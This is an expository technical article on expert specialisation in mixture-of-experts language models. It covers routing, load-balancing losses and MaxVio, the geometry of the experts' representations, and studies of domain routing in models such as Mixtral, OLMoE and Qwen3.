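# Reading expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts models from the geometry of representations

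## How a mixture-of-experts layer works, and four things "specialisation" can mean

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on any given input. Most current examples are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. In an ordinary layer, every hidden state passes through the same feed-forward network, which transforms one token at a time. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are separate feed-forward networks, eight in some models and hundreds in others, and a small router selects which few process each token. Running only a few experts reduces the computation per token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) presents Mixtral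 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token.

The idea dates from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which trained several separate networks so that each learned to handle a subset of the training cases. On a vowel discrimination task, the procedure found subtasks that a very simple network could solve. This work gave the method its name and led people to expect that experts specialise, but it is harder to establish whether they do. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (Liu, 2025) notes that researchers often infer specialisation only indirectly, from load balancing (how evenly the tokens spread over the experts) or from task performance. Liu and others have since tried to measure it from geometry, using how widely the hidden states that reach an expert spread out, how much the inputs of different experts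 overlap, and how similar the functions computed by the experts are.

### From hidden state to output

Call the hidden state that enters the layer $x$. In Mixtral it has 4,096 entries. The router stores one vector $w_e$ of the same length for each expert $e$ and computes a score $s_e = w_e \cdot x$, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, call $w_e$ the expert's centroid, which gives the right picture: other things equal, a token goes to the experts whose vectors point most nearly in its own direction. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ highest scores and discards the rest. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns the survivors into positive weights. The chosen experts then process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

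$$y=\sum_{e=1}^{E} g_e(x)\,f_e(x),\qquad g_e(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{j\in \mathrm{TopK}(x)}\exp(s_j)} & e\in \mathrm{TopK}(x)\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts and $f_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$. The model then adds $y$ to the hidden state from before the layer, so the experts adjust the token's representation rather than replace it.

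A typical expert has three linear maps, as *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Two project the input to an intermediate size. The expert applies a nonlinear function to one result, then multiplies the output by the other result, entry by entry. The third map projects the product back to the original size.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, $k=2$, and hidden states with two entries. If the token's hidden state is (1, 2) and the router's vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so experts 1 and 2 run. The outputs in the table are invented, but the weights are calculated from the scores.

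| Expert | Score | Expert's output | Weight: top-2, softmax over survivors | Weight: top-2, softmax over all | Weight: fully soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (4, 0) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −1 | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Layer output $y$ | | | (2.92, 0.54) | (2.58, 0.47) | (2.72, 0.74) |

Mixtral applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so their weights always sum to one. OLMoE, an open model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies the softmax to all 64 experts' scores and then keeps the top eight weights. These therefore sum to less than one (0.88 in the toy layer), and the total varies from token to token. If OLMoE's router gave all 64 experts the same score, the eight selected weights would sum to only 0.125.

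In fully soft routing, every expert processes every token and the softmax covers all the experts. Early mixtures usually worked this way, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, and the compute they needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of experts, which top-k routing avoids. The choice of routing also changes what "an expert's inputs" means. They are a definite set of tokens under top-k routing, but all the tokens, at different weights, under fully soft routing, where expert 4 above still processes this token with a weight of 0.03.

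Dai and colleagues added two features that many later models adopted in some form. They split each expert into smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, which keeps the amount of computation the same but allows many more combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 pairs, while choosing 8 from 64 allows about 4.4 billion sets. They also set some experts aside as shared experts, which bypass the router and process every token, so only the routed experts can differ in which tokens they receive. The shared experts should learn the knowledge that all tokens need, so that each routed expert doesn't have to learn it again.

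### Four meanings of one word

Dai and colleagues use "specialisation" to mean that each expert acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". This describes an aim but doesn't specify what to measure, and researchers have measured at least four different properties.

Assignment specialisation means only that different experts receive different tokens. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small transformers learned an arithmetic task with two operations, +7 and +1. In the training run with the sharpest division, one expert received 88% of the +7 tokens and another received 87% of the +1 tokens. Other runs divided the tokens much less cleanly. Normalised mutual information between expert and operation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, averaged 0.28 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Random routing would give 0.0008. *Sparsity and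 Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires that an expert run only when the input contains the concepts it specialises in.

Input-region specialisation means that the hidden states sent to different experts lie in different directions or regions. Cui, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing*, describe this as the usual reading in the classical literature. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, made it the working principle of a network that splits its input space into nested regions and learns a separate mapping in each. Assigning different tokens to different experts does not guarantee this kind of specialisation. If each token were assigned to an expert at random, no two experts would share a token, but every expert's tokens would cover the same region.

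Functional specialisation means that different experts compute different outputs from the same input. Testing for it requires feeding one hidden state to several experts, including some the router would not have picked. Causal specialisation means that removing or replacing an expert damages particular behaviour that the other experts cannot supply. In the arithmetic models, which are a small, clean case, removing the expert that handled most +7 tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 on +7 and 0.06 on +1.

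Copying an expert pulls these properties apart. Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling" an ordinary trained model, and the conventional recipe, as Qwen, the model group at Alibaba, explains, simply replicates the feed-forward network several times. Suppose that a developer makes two copies and attaches a router that sends program code to copy A and prose to copy B. Assignment specialisation is then perfect. Input-region specialisation is probably strong as well, because code and prose tend to have different hidden states. But the copies compute the same function, and deleting B and sending its tokens to A would change nothing. Any measure that looks only at routing or at inputs would count two specialists here. (Qwen's own recipe departs from this one: it cuts the network into segments, one per expert, and adds randomness at the start.)

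Experts can also be general in the inputs they receive but specialised in the outputs they promote. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes "task experts" in the deep layers of OLMoE that may take in tokens from any subject area but consistently promote specific output tokens, such as those that close a LaTeX bracket. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found that experts whose inputs overlap heavily in space can still be useful together. Adding a token's lower-ranked experts improved prediction of the next token in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. *Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of image models, found that experts that responded most strongly to different pictures still arranged the pictures in very similar patterns of distances. Evidence for one kind of specialisation is therefore at best weak evidence about the others.

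### The linear algebra behind the measures

Covariance measures how the entries of a set of vectors vary together. Suppose four tokens reach an expert, with hidden states (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each entry has variance 5, and the covariance between the two entries is 4, so they tend to be large or small together. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the points spread most, next most, and so on. Here the first component runs along (1, 1), with variance 9, and the second runs along (1, −1), with variance 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total variance. If effective rank is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, this expert's inputs have effective rank one, even though each input has two entries.

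The calculation subtracts the average hidden state before measuring spread. If the inputs to two experts form identical clouds in distant places, their principal components are therefore identical, and a measure based only on those components will not show that the experts serve different regions.

To study what an expert does with its inputs, rather than which inputs it gets, the usual tool is the Jacobian. An expert is not a linear function, but close to any one input it behaves almost like one, and the Jacobian is the matrix of that local linear map: its entries give the rate at which each output changes with each input. Take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1^2,\;x_1x_2)$ at the point (1, 2). Its Jacobian there is

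$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first input increases by 0.1, this matrix gives a predicted change of (0.2, 0.2) in the output; the true change is (0.21, 0.2). At the point (3, 2), the same function has a different Jacobian, with rows (6, 0) and (2, 3). An expert likewise has a different Jacobian at every token, so comparing experts requires summarising many matrices. Liu averages them over tokens, using the router's weights.

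The singular values of a matrix describe how strongly it stretches its inputs. All nudges of length 1 form a circle, which $J$ turns into an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. For this matrix they are about 2.92 and 0.68, so a nudge in the most sensitive direction comes out almost three times as long, and one in the least sensitive direction loses about a third of its length. The largest singular value therefore measures an expert's worst-case sensitivity to small changes. Singular values also give the variances along the principal components. Stacking the hidden states into a table and subtracting their average gives a matrix whose squared singular values, divided by the number of tokens, are those variances. The four tokens above give singular values 6 and 2, and so variances 9 and 1.

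Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have cosine 0.8, while (1, 2) and (−2, 1) have cosine 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have cosine 1. The same formula works for matrices once they are flattened, meaning their entries are written out in one long row. Flattened, $J$ becomes (2, 0, 2, 1) and the identity matrix becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. The Jacobian alignment of two experts is the cosine similarity of their flattened average Jacobians.

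### Why unrelated vectors look perpendicular

A cosine near zero seems to say that two experts have nothing in common. In high dimensions it is also what two vectors give when nothing at all has pushed them apart. Let $u$ and $v$ have $D$ independent entries each, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$. Their dot product is a sum of $D$ terms $u_iv_i$, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2\sigma_v^2$. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_u\sigma_v$. The lengths do not cancel: they are close to $\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_u$ and $\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_v$. Dividing gives

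$$\text{standard deviation of the cosine}\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_u\sigma_v}{\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_u\cdot\sqrt{D}\,\sigma_v}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}$$

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same scaling. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an even shorter argument for vectors that point in uniformly random directions. If we scale two vectors to length 1 and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $D$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/D$.

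With $D=2$, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a small cosine is a notable coincidence. With $D=64$, the standard deviation is 0.125. For $D=768$, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates a standard deviation of 0.036, with more than 99.7% of random pairs within 0.108 of zero. Flattening a matrix into a vector makes the dimension grow quickly. Liu's hidden states have 64 entries, so a flattened Jacobian has 64 × 64 = 4,096, and the standard deviation expected by chance is 1/64, or about 0.016. This is the baseline for judging the near-zero alignments that Liu reports.

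Comparing many pairs also produces outliers by chance. Sixty-four experts form 2,016 pairs, and about five of those pairs should lie more than three standard deviations from zero even if all the vectors are random. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out how the largest and smallest angles among random vectors are distributed.

The $1/\sqrt{D}$ rule assumes independent entries with mean zero, and real hidden states often violate both conditions. If every vector contains the same fixed offset, equal in length to its random part, the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors rises from 0 to 0.5. If the vectors have 4,096 entries but vary evenly along only ten directions, the scatter of the cosines is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, which is twenty times the formula's value for $D = 4096$. The formula is a first check, but the chance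 level for a particular model has to be measured from that model's own vectors, for example with a random split of its tokens.

### The models that recur

Most of the published measurements come from a handful of models whose weights anyone can download. The figures below come from Jiang and colleagues for Mixtral, Qwen for Qwen1.5-MoE, Muennighoff and colleagues for OLMoE, Dai and colleagues for DeepSeek-MoE, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Newer designs use more and smaller experts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 experts and runs ten of them plus one shared expert, about 2% of the total. Evidence from Mixtral's eight large experts may not apply to such models.

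| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Share of routed experts that run | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |

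## Load balance as a sign of specialisation

Developers of mixture-of-experts models monitor how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts, and nearly all of them adjust the training to balance the load. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, experts that the router favours early on get more updates than the others and soon dominate the layer, which leaves most of its parameters redundant. Second, large models keep different experts on different processors, so an overloaded expert holds up the whole layer. Both reasons apply whether or not the experts learn different things.

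### How developers measure and enforce balance

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early work on sparse mixture-of-experts layers, penalised the squared coefficient of variation of the load, which is the variance of the experts' loads divided by the square of their mean. It also reported the load of the busiest expert as a multiple of the average, because that number matters most on distributed hardware. Most later models use a different penalty, the auxiliary loss:

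$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of all assignments that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for expert $i$ before top-k selection discards anything. Training adds a small multiple of this to the ordinary prediction loss. The counts $f_i$ give no usable gradient, since a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was. They act as prices instead, and the router lowers the loss by moving probability away from expensive experts. (This has a geometric side effect: a component that all hidden states share raises an expert's score on every token at once, so balancing discourages the router from using it.)

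With perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$ and the loss is 1. If a router with four experts instead sends every token to experts 1 and 2, with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, then $f$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the loss is 4 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) point out in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* that when $f_i=P_i$, the loss equals $N$ divided by the effective number of experts in use. In a layer of 64 experts, a loss of 2 would then mean that the router effectively uses 32.

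*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that if the average probabilities are uniform, the loss is the same whatever the actual load. For example, a router could give experts 1 and 2 a probability slightly above 0.25 on every token, and experts 3 and 4 slightly below. Experts 1 and 2 would then receive all the tokens, but the loss would still be almost exactly 1.

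A count of tokens avoids this problem. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced the statistic that most researchers now report, maximal violation or MaxVio:

$$\text{MaxVio}=\frac{\max_i \text{Load}_i-\overline{\text{Load}}}{\overline{\text{Load}}}$$

$\text{Load}_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $\overline{\text{Load}}$ is the mean across experts. A value of 0 means perfect balance, and 0.5 means that the busiest expert receives 50% more tokens than average. The maximum is $N/k-1$, reached when one expert receives every token. This is 7 for a layer like OLMoE's, which routes each token to eight of 64 experts.

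Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to balance the load without an auxiliary loss. They had found that a weak auxiliary loss lets routing collapse, while a strong one interferes with learning to predict text. Their method adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k selection. After every training batch, it lowers the bias of experts with above-average loads and raises the bias of those with below-average loads by a fixed step, typically 0.001. The bias affects only the selection, and the weight on a chosen expert's output still comes from the original score. Suppose a token scores 0.62 for an overloaded expert and 0.60 for an underloaded one, and only one can run. With a step of 0.001, the gap closes by 0.002 per batch, so the token changes experts after eleven batches if the scores and loads stay as they are.

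In a model with 1 billion parameters, this method reduced MaxVio from 0.72 with the auxiliary loss to 0.04. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 9.56 to 9.50. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 balances its load mainly with this method and adds a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

The bias can outweigh the router's scores. In some layers of the open model Kimi-K3, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens, and occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. Which expert receives such a token depends on the load across experts as well as on how well the expert matches the token.

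### Even load without specialisation

A router that picked experts at random would have a lower MaxVio than any of these trained models. If it chose eight of 64 experts for each of a million tokens, the average expert would receive 125,000, with a standard deviation of about 330. The busiest expert would typically exceed the mean by about 0.6%, for a MaxVio of 0.006. Random routing therefore achieves almost the ideal value, so a good score isn't evidence of learning. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that even an untrained, random linear router naturally spreads tokens over the experts as long as the hidden states are diverse.

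Balance can also hide duplication. *Expert Race* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of image-generating models, illustrates this with four tokens, each sent to two of four experts. In one arrangement, tokens A and B go to experts 1 and 2, and tokens C and D go to experts 3 and 4. In the other, A goes to experts 1 and 3, B to 1 and 4, C to 2 and 3, and D to 2 and 4.

| Expert | Tokens received, duplicated arrangement | Tokens received, varied arrangement |
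|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | C, D |
| 3 | C, D | A, C |
| 4 | C, D | B, D |

Every expert receives two tokens in both arrangements, so MaxVio is 0 in both. The Hamming distance between two experts, which is the number of tokens that one of them receives and the other doesn't, tells the arrangements apart:

| Pair of experts | Distance, duplicated | Distance, varied |
|---|---|---|
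| 1 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The zeros mark pairs of experts that receive exactly the same tokens. The varied arrangement has no such pairs, although two experts may share a token. The mean distance is the same in both columns because each token separates the $k$ experts that receive it from the $N-k$ that don't, which adds $k(N-k)=4$ to the total whichever experts the router picks. The duplication therefore can't be detected from the mean distance over all pairs or from the load counts.

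Two experts that always run together are equivalent to one expert of twice the width. If the four experts in a layer form two such pairs, a router that selects two experts is in effect choosing one of two wider experts. The experts in a pair may still compute different functions, but the router can no longer select one without the other.

Yuan and colleagues then measured both properties in a model with 32 experts that sends each token to four of them on average. Without any balancing, MaxVio was 6.4, close to its ceiling of 7, and their score for how fully the router used the possible pairs of experts was 19%. The auxiliary loss lowered MaxVio to 2.1 and raised pair usage to 72%, so in practice balancing removed a good deal of duplication, at least from a router that had nearly collapsed. But image quality got slightly worse, with the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) rising from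 11.38 to 11.67. A loss that directly penalises the router for repeatedly choosing the same pairs did better on all three measures, with a MaxVio of 0.85, pair usage of 83% and a distance of 10.77.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the auxiliary load-balancing loss often makes experts in language models overlap. By adding other losses, they cut the overlap by up to 45%, while MaxVio, a measure of load imbalance, stayed at the baseline level.

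### Specialisation with uneven load

Conversely, a router can have perfect assignment specialisation and an uneven load. Suppose that a training corpus is 50% prose, 30% code, 10% mathematics and 10% tables, and that the router sends each kind of text to its own expert. MaxVio is then 1.0 and the auxiliary loss is 1.44. To even out the load, the router would have to send half of the prose tokens and a sixth of the code tokens to the experts for mathematics and tables.

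Candocia and colleagues studied mixtures on data whose correct division was known. They generated the data from a fixed number of clusters, each with its own linear rule, and fitted more experts than clusters. Some surplus is useful because each cluster needs at least one expert that starts near it. With $m$ equally common clusters and random starting points, covering them all takes on the order of $m\log m$ experts, or about 23 for ten clusters. When training could set each expert's overall share freely, the router ended up using about as many experts as there were clusters, and the researchers could delete the rest without losing accuracy. This no longer held when load-balancing penalties spread the routing over the surplus experts. Real text has no agreed number of clusters, and experts in language models are not linear, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result shows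 that a balancing penalty can move a router away from a division known to be correct.

*Function Over Form* (2026) used a loss that pushes experts to specialise and also found uneven load, with MaxVio staying high throughout a 1,000-step comparison. Copying busy experts onto more devices then evened out the hardware load, which suggests that engineers can balance the hardware without forcing every expert to do the same amount of work.

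*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that even strongly separated experts can divide the tokens equally, so specialisation does not require an uneven load. The proof shows that such a division exists, but not that training will produce it.

### The batch over which developers count the load

Whether balancing interferes with specialisation depends a lot on which tokens have to be balanced. In large training runs, each group of processors handles a micro-batch of only a few sequences, often all from one domain, while the global batch contains hundreds of sequences from many domains. Qiu and colleagues found that most open training software computed the auxiliary loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

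Suppose one micro-batch contains code and another prose. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, in equal shares, and its probabilities match these shares. Within each micro-batch only two of the four experts are busy, so the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Over both micro-batches together, each expert has a quarter of the load and the loss is 1, its value at perfect balance. The same routing therefore counts as badly unbalanced when the loss is computed on each micro-batch separately, and as perfectly balanced when it is computed on both together. *ϕ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason. Because a balance penalty is a curved function, its average over small batches differs from its value for the data as a whole, and this difference pushes the router to balance every batch separately.

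Qiu and colleagues fixed this by sharing the counts $f_i$ across processors, which adds little communication because there is only one number per expert. When a cluster was too small to process the whole global batch at once, they accumulated the counts over several steps. They trained models of three sizes; the table shows the smallest and largest batches they compared in one run of each. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

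| Total parameters | Sequences over which load is counted | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 15 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

Routing also changed. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection frequencies on English literature were nearly all the same, and no expert exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Uniform routing would give about 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.025 in the larger two. Chinese literature, Chinese law and general Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code.

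The improvement came from the greater variety of tokens in a larger batch, rather than from less noisy counts. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the counts from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. Weakening the micro-batch loss to a half or an eighth of its usual strength barely helped. The problem isn't specific to the auxiliary loss, since perplexity with bias-based balancing also improved, from 8.521 to 8.080, when the counts covered 512 sequences instead of four. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly with global-batch balancing, mostly because the load within each micro-batch was less even.

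These experiments are good evidence that the scope of balancing affects how much expert assignment specialises by domain. They don't establish that the specialisation caused the better scores, since loosening the constraint on the router might improve scores for other reasons. Qiu and colleagues note that their analysis of specialisation is based mainly on selection frequencies.

The result also affects how to interpret older models. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak domain specialisation of early models such as OpenMoE to micro-batch balancing. According to the paper, Qwen3 balances over the global batch and DeepSeek-V3 relies on the bias method. Two models can therefore have equally low MaxVio over a large test set even if they were trained under very different balancing pressures.

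### Failures that token counts miss

Many developers also add a router z-loss, which limits the size of the router's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is the score of expert $i$ on token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses this loss, with a coefficient of 0.0001, only to guard against numerical problems. The loss cannot measure balance, because it is zero if 512 experts all score −6.24 and practically zero if one expert scores 0 on every token and all the others score −100.

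Li, Jin and colleagues studied the z-loss in models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. They conclude that people often mistake it for a balancing tool, and that a large coefficient causes the experts in the last layer to collapse. In the first layers the z-loss helps, because the usual problem there is the opposite of collapse. Token counts can be perfectly even while many experts respond to similar tokens, contribute little to the output and never develop distinct roles. Li and colleagues call this under-specialisation, and MaxVio stays near zero while it happens.

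Li and colleagues used two other measurements to detect it. One applies the MaxVio formula to the total weight that the router puts on each expert's output instead of the number of tokens. In the varied arrangement of four tokens above, suppose that expert 1 gets a weight of 0.9 on both of its tokens, while experts 2, 3 and 4 split C and D evenly. The total weights are then 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, so the weight-based MaxVio is 0.8, while the count-based one is still 0. The other measurement is the gap between the highest and the lowest score among the eight chosen experts. A small gap means that the router barely distinguishes between them, and Li and colleagues infer that such experts are interchangeable. But a small gap is not enough to show this, because two experts can have nearly equal scores on a token and still compute different outputs from it.

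A low MaxVio limits how many experts can be idle. If $m$ of $N$ experts receive no tokens, the others must process their share, and MaxVio is at least $m/(N-m)$. In a layer of 64 experts, a MaxVio of 0.04 means at most two are idle. Published values are often averages over layers, which weakens the guarantee for any single layer. Receiving tokens is only a precondition for assignment specialisation. Token counts don't show where an expert's inputs lie, what it computes from them or whether other experts could replace it.

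Even an expert with a full share of tokens may contribute almost nothing. Jin and colleagues trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, and saw the weights of experts in the lower layers shrink, eventually to less than a tenth of their initial size. The training loss and balance statistics looked healthy, yet switching off every routed expert in an affected layer hardly changed the model's quality. The researchers traced the shrinkage partly to the optimiser, which was suppressing the experts' very small updates while weight decay kept shrinking their weights. Changing the optimiser's settings restored the size of the weights, but performance on downstream tasks didn't improve accordingly. Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in released models, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro.

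## Routing by topic, and why the router follows hidden-state geometry

Researchers usually study which tokens each expert receives by sorting texts into domains such as code, mathematics and medicine, and comparing how the router distributes each domain's tokens among the experts. Differences between domains are the most common evidence that experts specialise.

### The share of a domain's tokens that reaches each expert

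Muennighoff and colleagues measure the specialisation of expert $e$ in domain $D$ by a routed-token ratio:

$$r_{e,D}=\frac{n_{e,D}}{n_D}$$

Here $n_D$ is the number of tokens from the domain, and $n_{e,D}$ is the number of those routed to expert $e$. Each token goes to $k$ experts, so the ratios for one domain add up to $k$, and even routing over $E$ experts gives each a ratio of $k/E$. An expert that receives half of all code tokens therefore gets four times the even share of 12.5% in OLMoE, but only twice the even share of 25% in Mixtral. Muennighoff and colleagues found little domain specialisation in Mixtral compared with OLMoE. They suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one ordinary model, which would limit how far they could diverge.

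In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured domain preferences in six models, using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain, they first identified the experts with unusually many neurons (entries in an expert's intermediate vector) that mattered only to that domain. They then counted which experts the router chose on fresh texts. The table shows three of the models.

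| Model | Share of experts picked for a domain | Their share of that domain's traffic | Their share of other domains' traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 40% | 14% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 27% | 23% |

The preference is strong in Qwen3 and barely visible in Qwen1.5-MoE. Even in Qwen3, 60% of a domain's traffic goes to other experts, and the experts picked for that domain receive close to an even share of the traffic from other domains, so they serve several domains but favour one. With broader categories, the preference can almost disappear. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that routing across the subsets of the Pile, a large text collection, stayed close to the proportions of the corpus.

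Vocabulary alone can also make experts look specialised by domain. Code has more brackets than prose, so a router that sent every bracket to expert 5 would give that expert a high ratio for code, whatever the surrounding text was about. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported fairly clear specialisation by natural language, but its tokeniser usually gives different languages different tokens, and individual tokens went very consistently to a few fixed experts.

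Token identity predicts routing less well in newer models. Lasy and colleagues used it to predict which experts would run, and scored the predictions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed experts and false alarms. The score was 0.56 in OLMoE and 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. Adding the previous token raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.36, while features extracted from the hidden state gave 0.74 and 0.73. Zhou and colleagues found that domains differ in which neurons matter, and most of that difference remained when they looked at tokens that occur in all their domains. Vocabulary therefore accounts for only part of topic routing.

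### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, conclude that domain specialisation is much rarer than people believe. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the general-knowledge test MMLU. DeepSeek-V2-Lite routes each token to six of 64 experts and adds two shared ones. They grouped MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, recorded the router's probabilities at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them by domain. Experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains became candidates for the "standing committee". The committee consisted of the candidates with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable one.

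In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues list, these committees have two to five members and receive 30% to 70% of the routing weight. The researchers support the finding with two statistics. The Jaccard similarity of two domains is the number of experts in both domains' top-$k$ lists, divided by the number in at least one of them. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the experts share the routing weight, from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 when one expert gets everything. The table adds a reference value for each statistic, calculated from $k$ and $E$.

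| Model | Jaccard: random lists | Jaccard: reported | Gini: same $k$ experts always share equally | Gini: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The Jaccard values are far above chance. In OLMoE, 0.87 means that two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. The Gini values add little, because a layer that always used the same $k$ experts equally would have a Gini coefficient of $1-k/E$, and the reported values are only slightly higher. Qwen3 has a higher Gini value, but it also runs a smaller fraction of its experts, which is enough to explain most of the difference. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead read the higher value as a sign that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few.

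The overlap may come from the prompts' last token rather than their domains. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few words, such as a request for the answer. If these prompts did, the router received nearly the same token in the same position every time, and similar routing would be unsurprising. The committee's membership also depends on $k$. When Wang, Xu and colleagues changed OLMoE's $k$ from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained, and fewer than 30% remained at $k=12$ or $k=16$.

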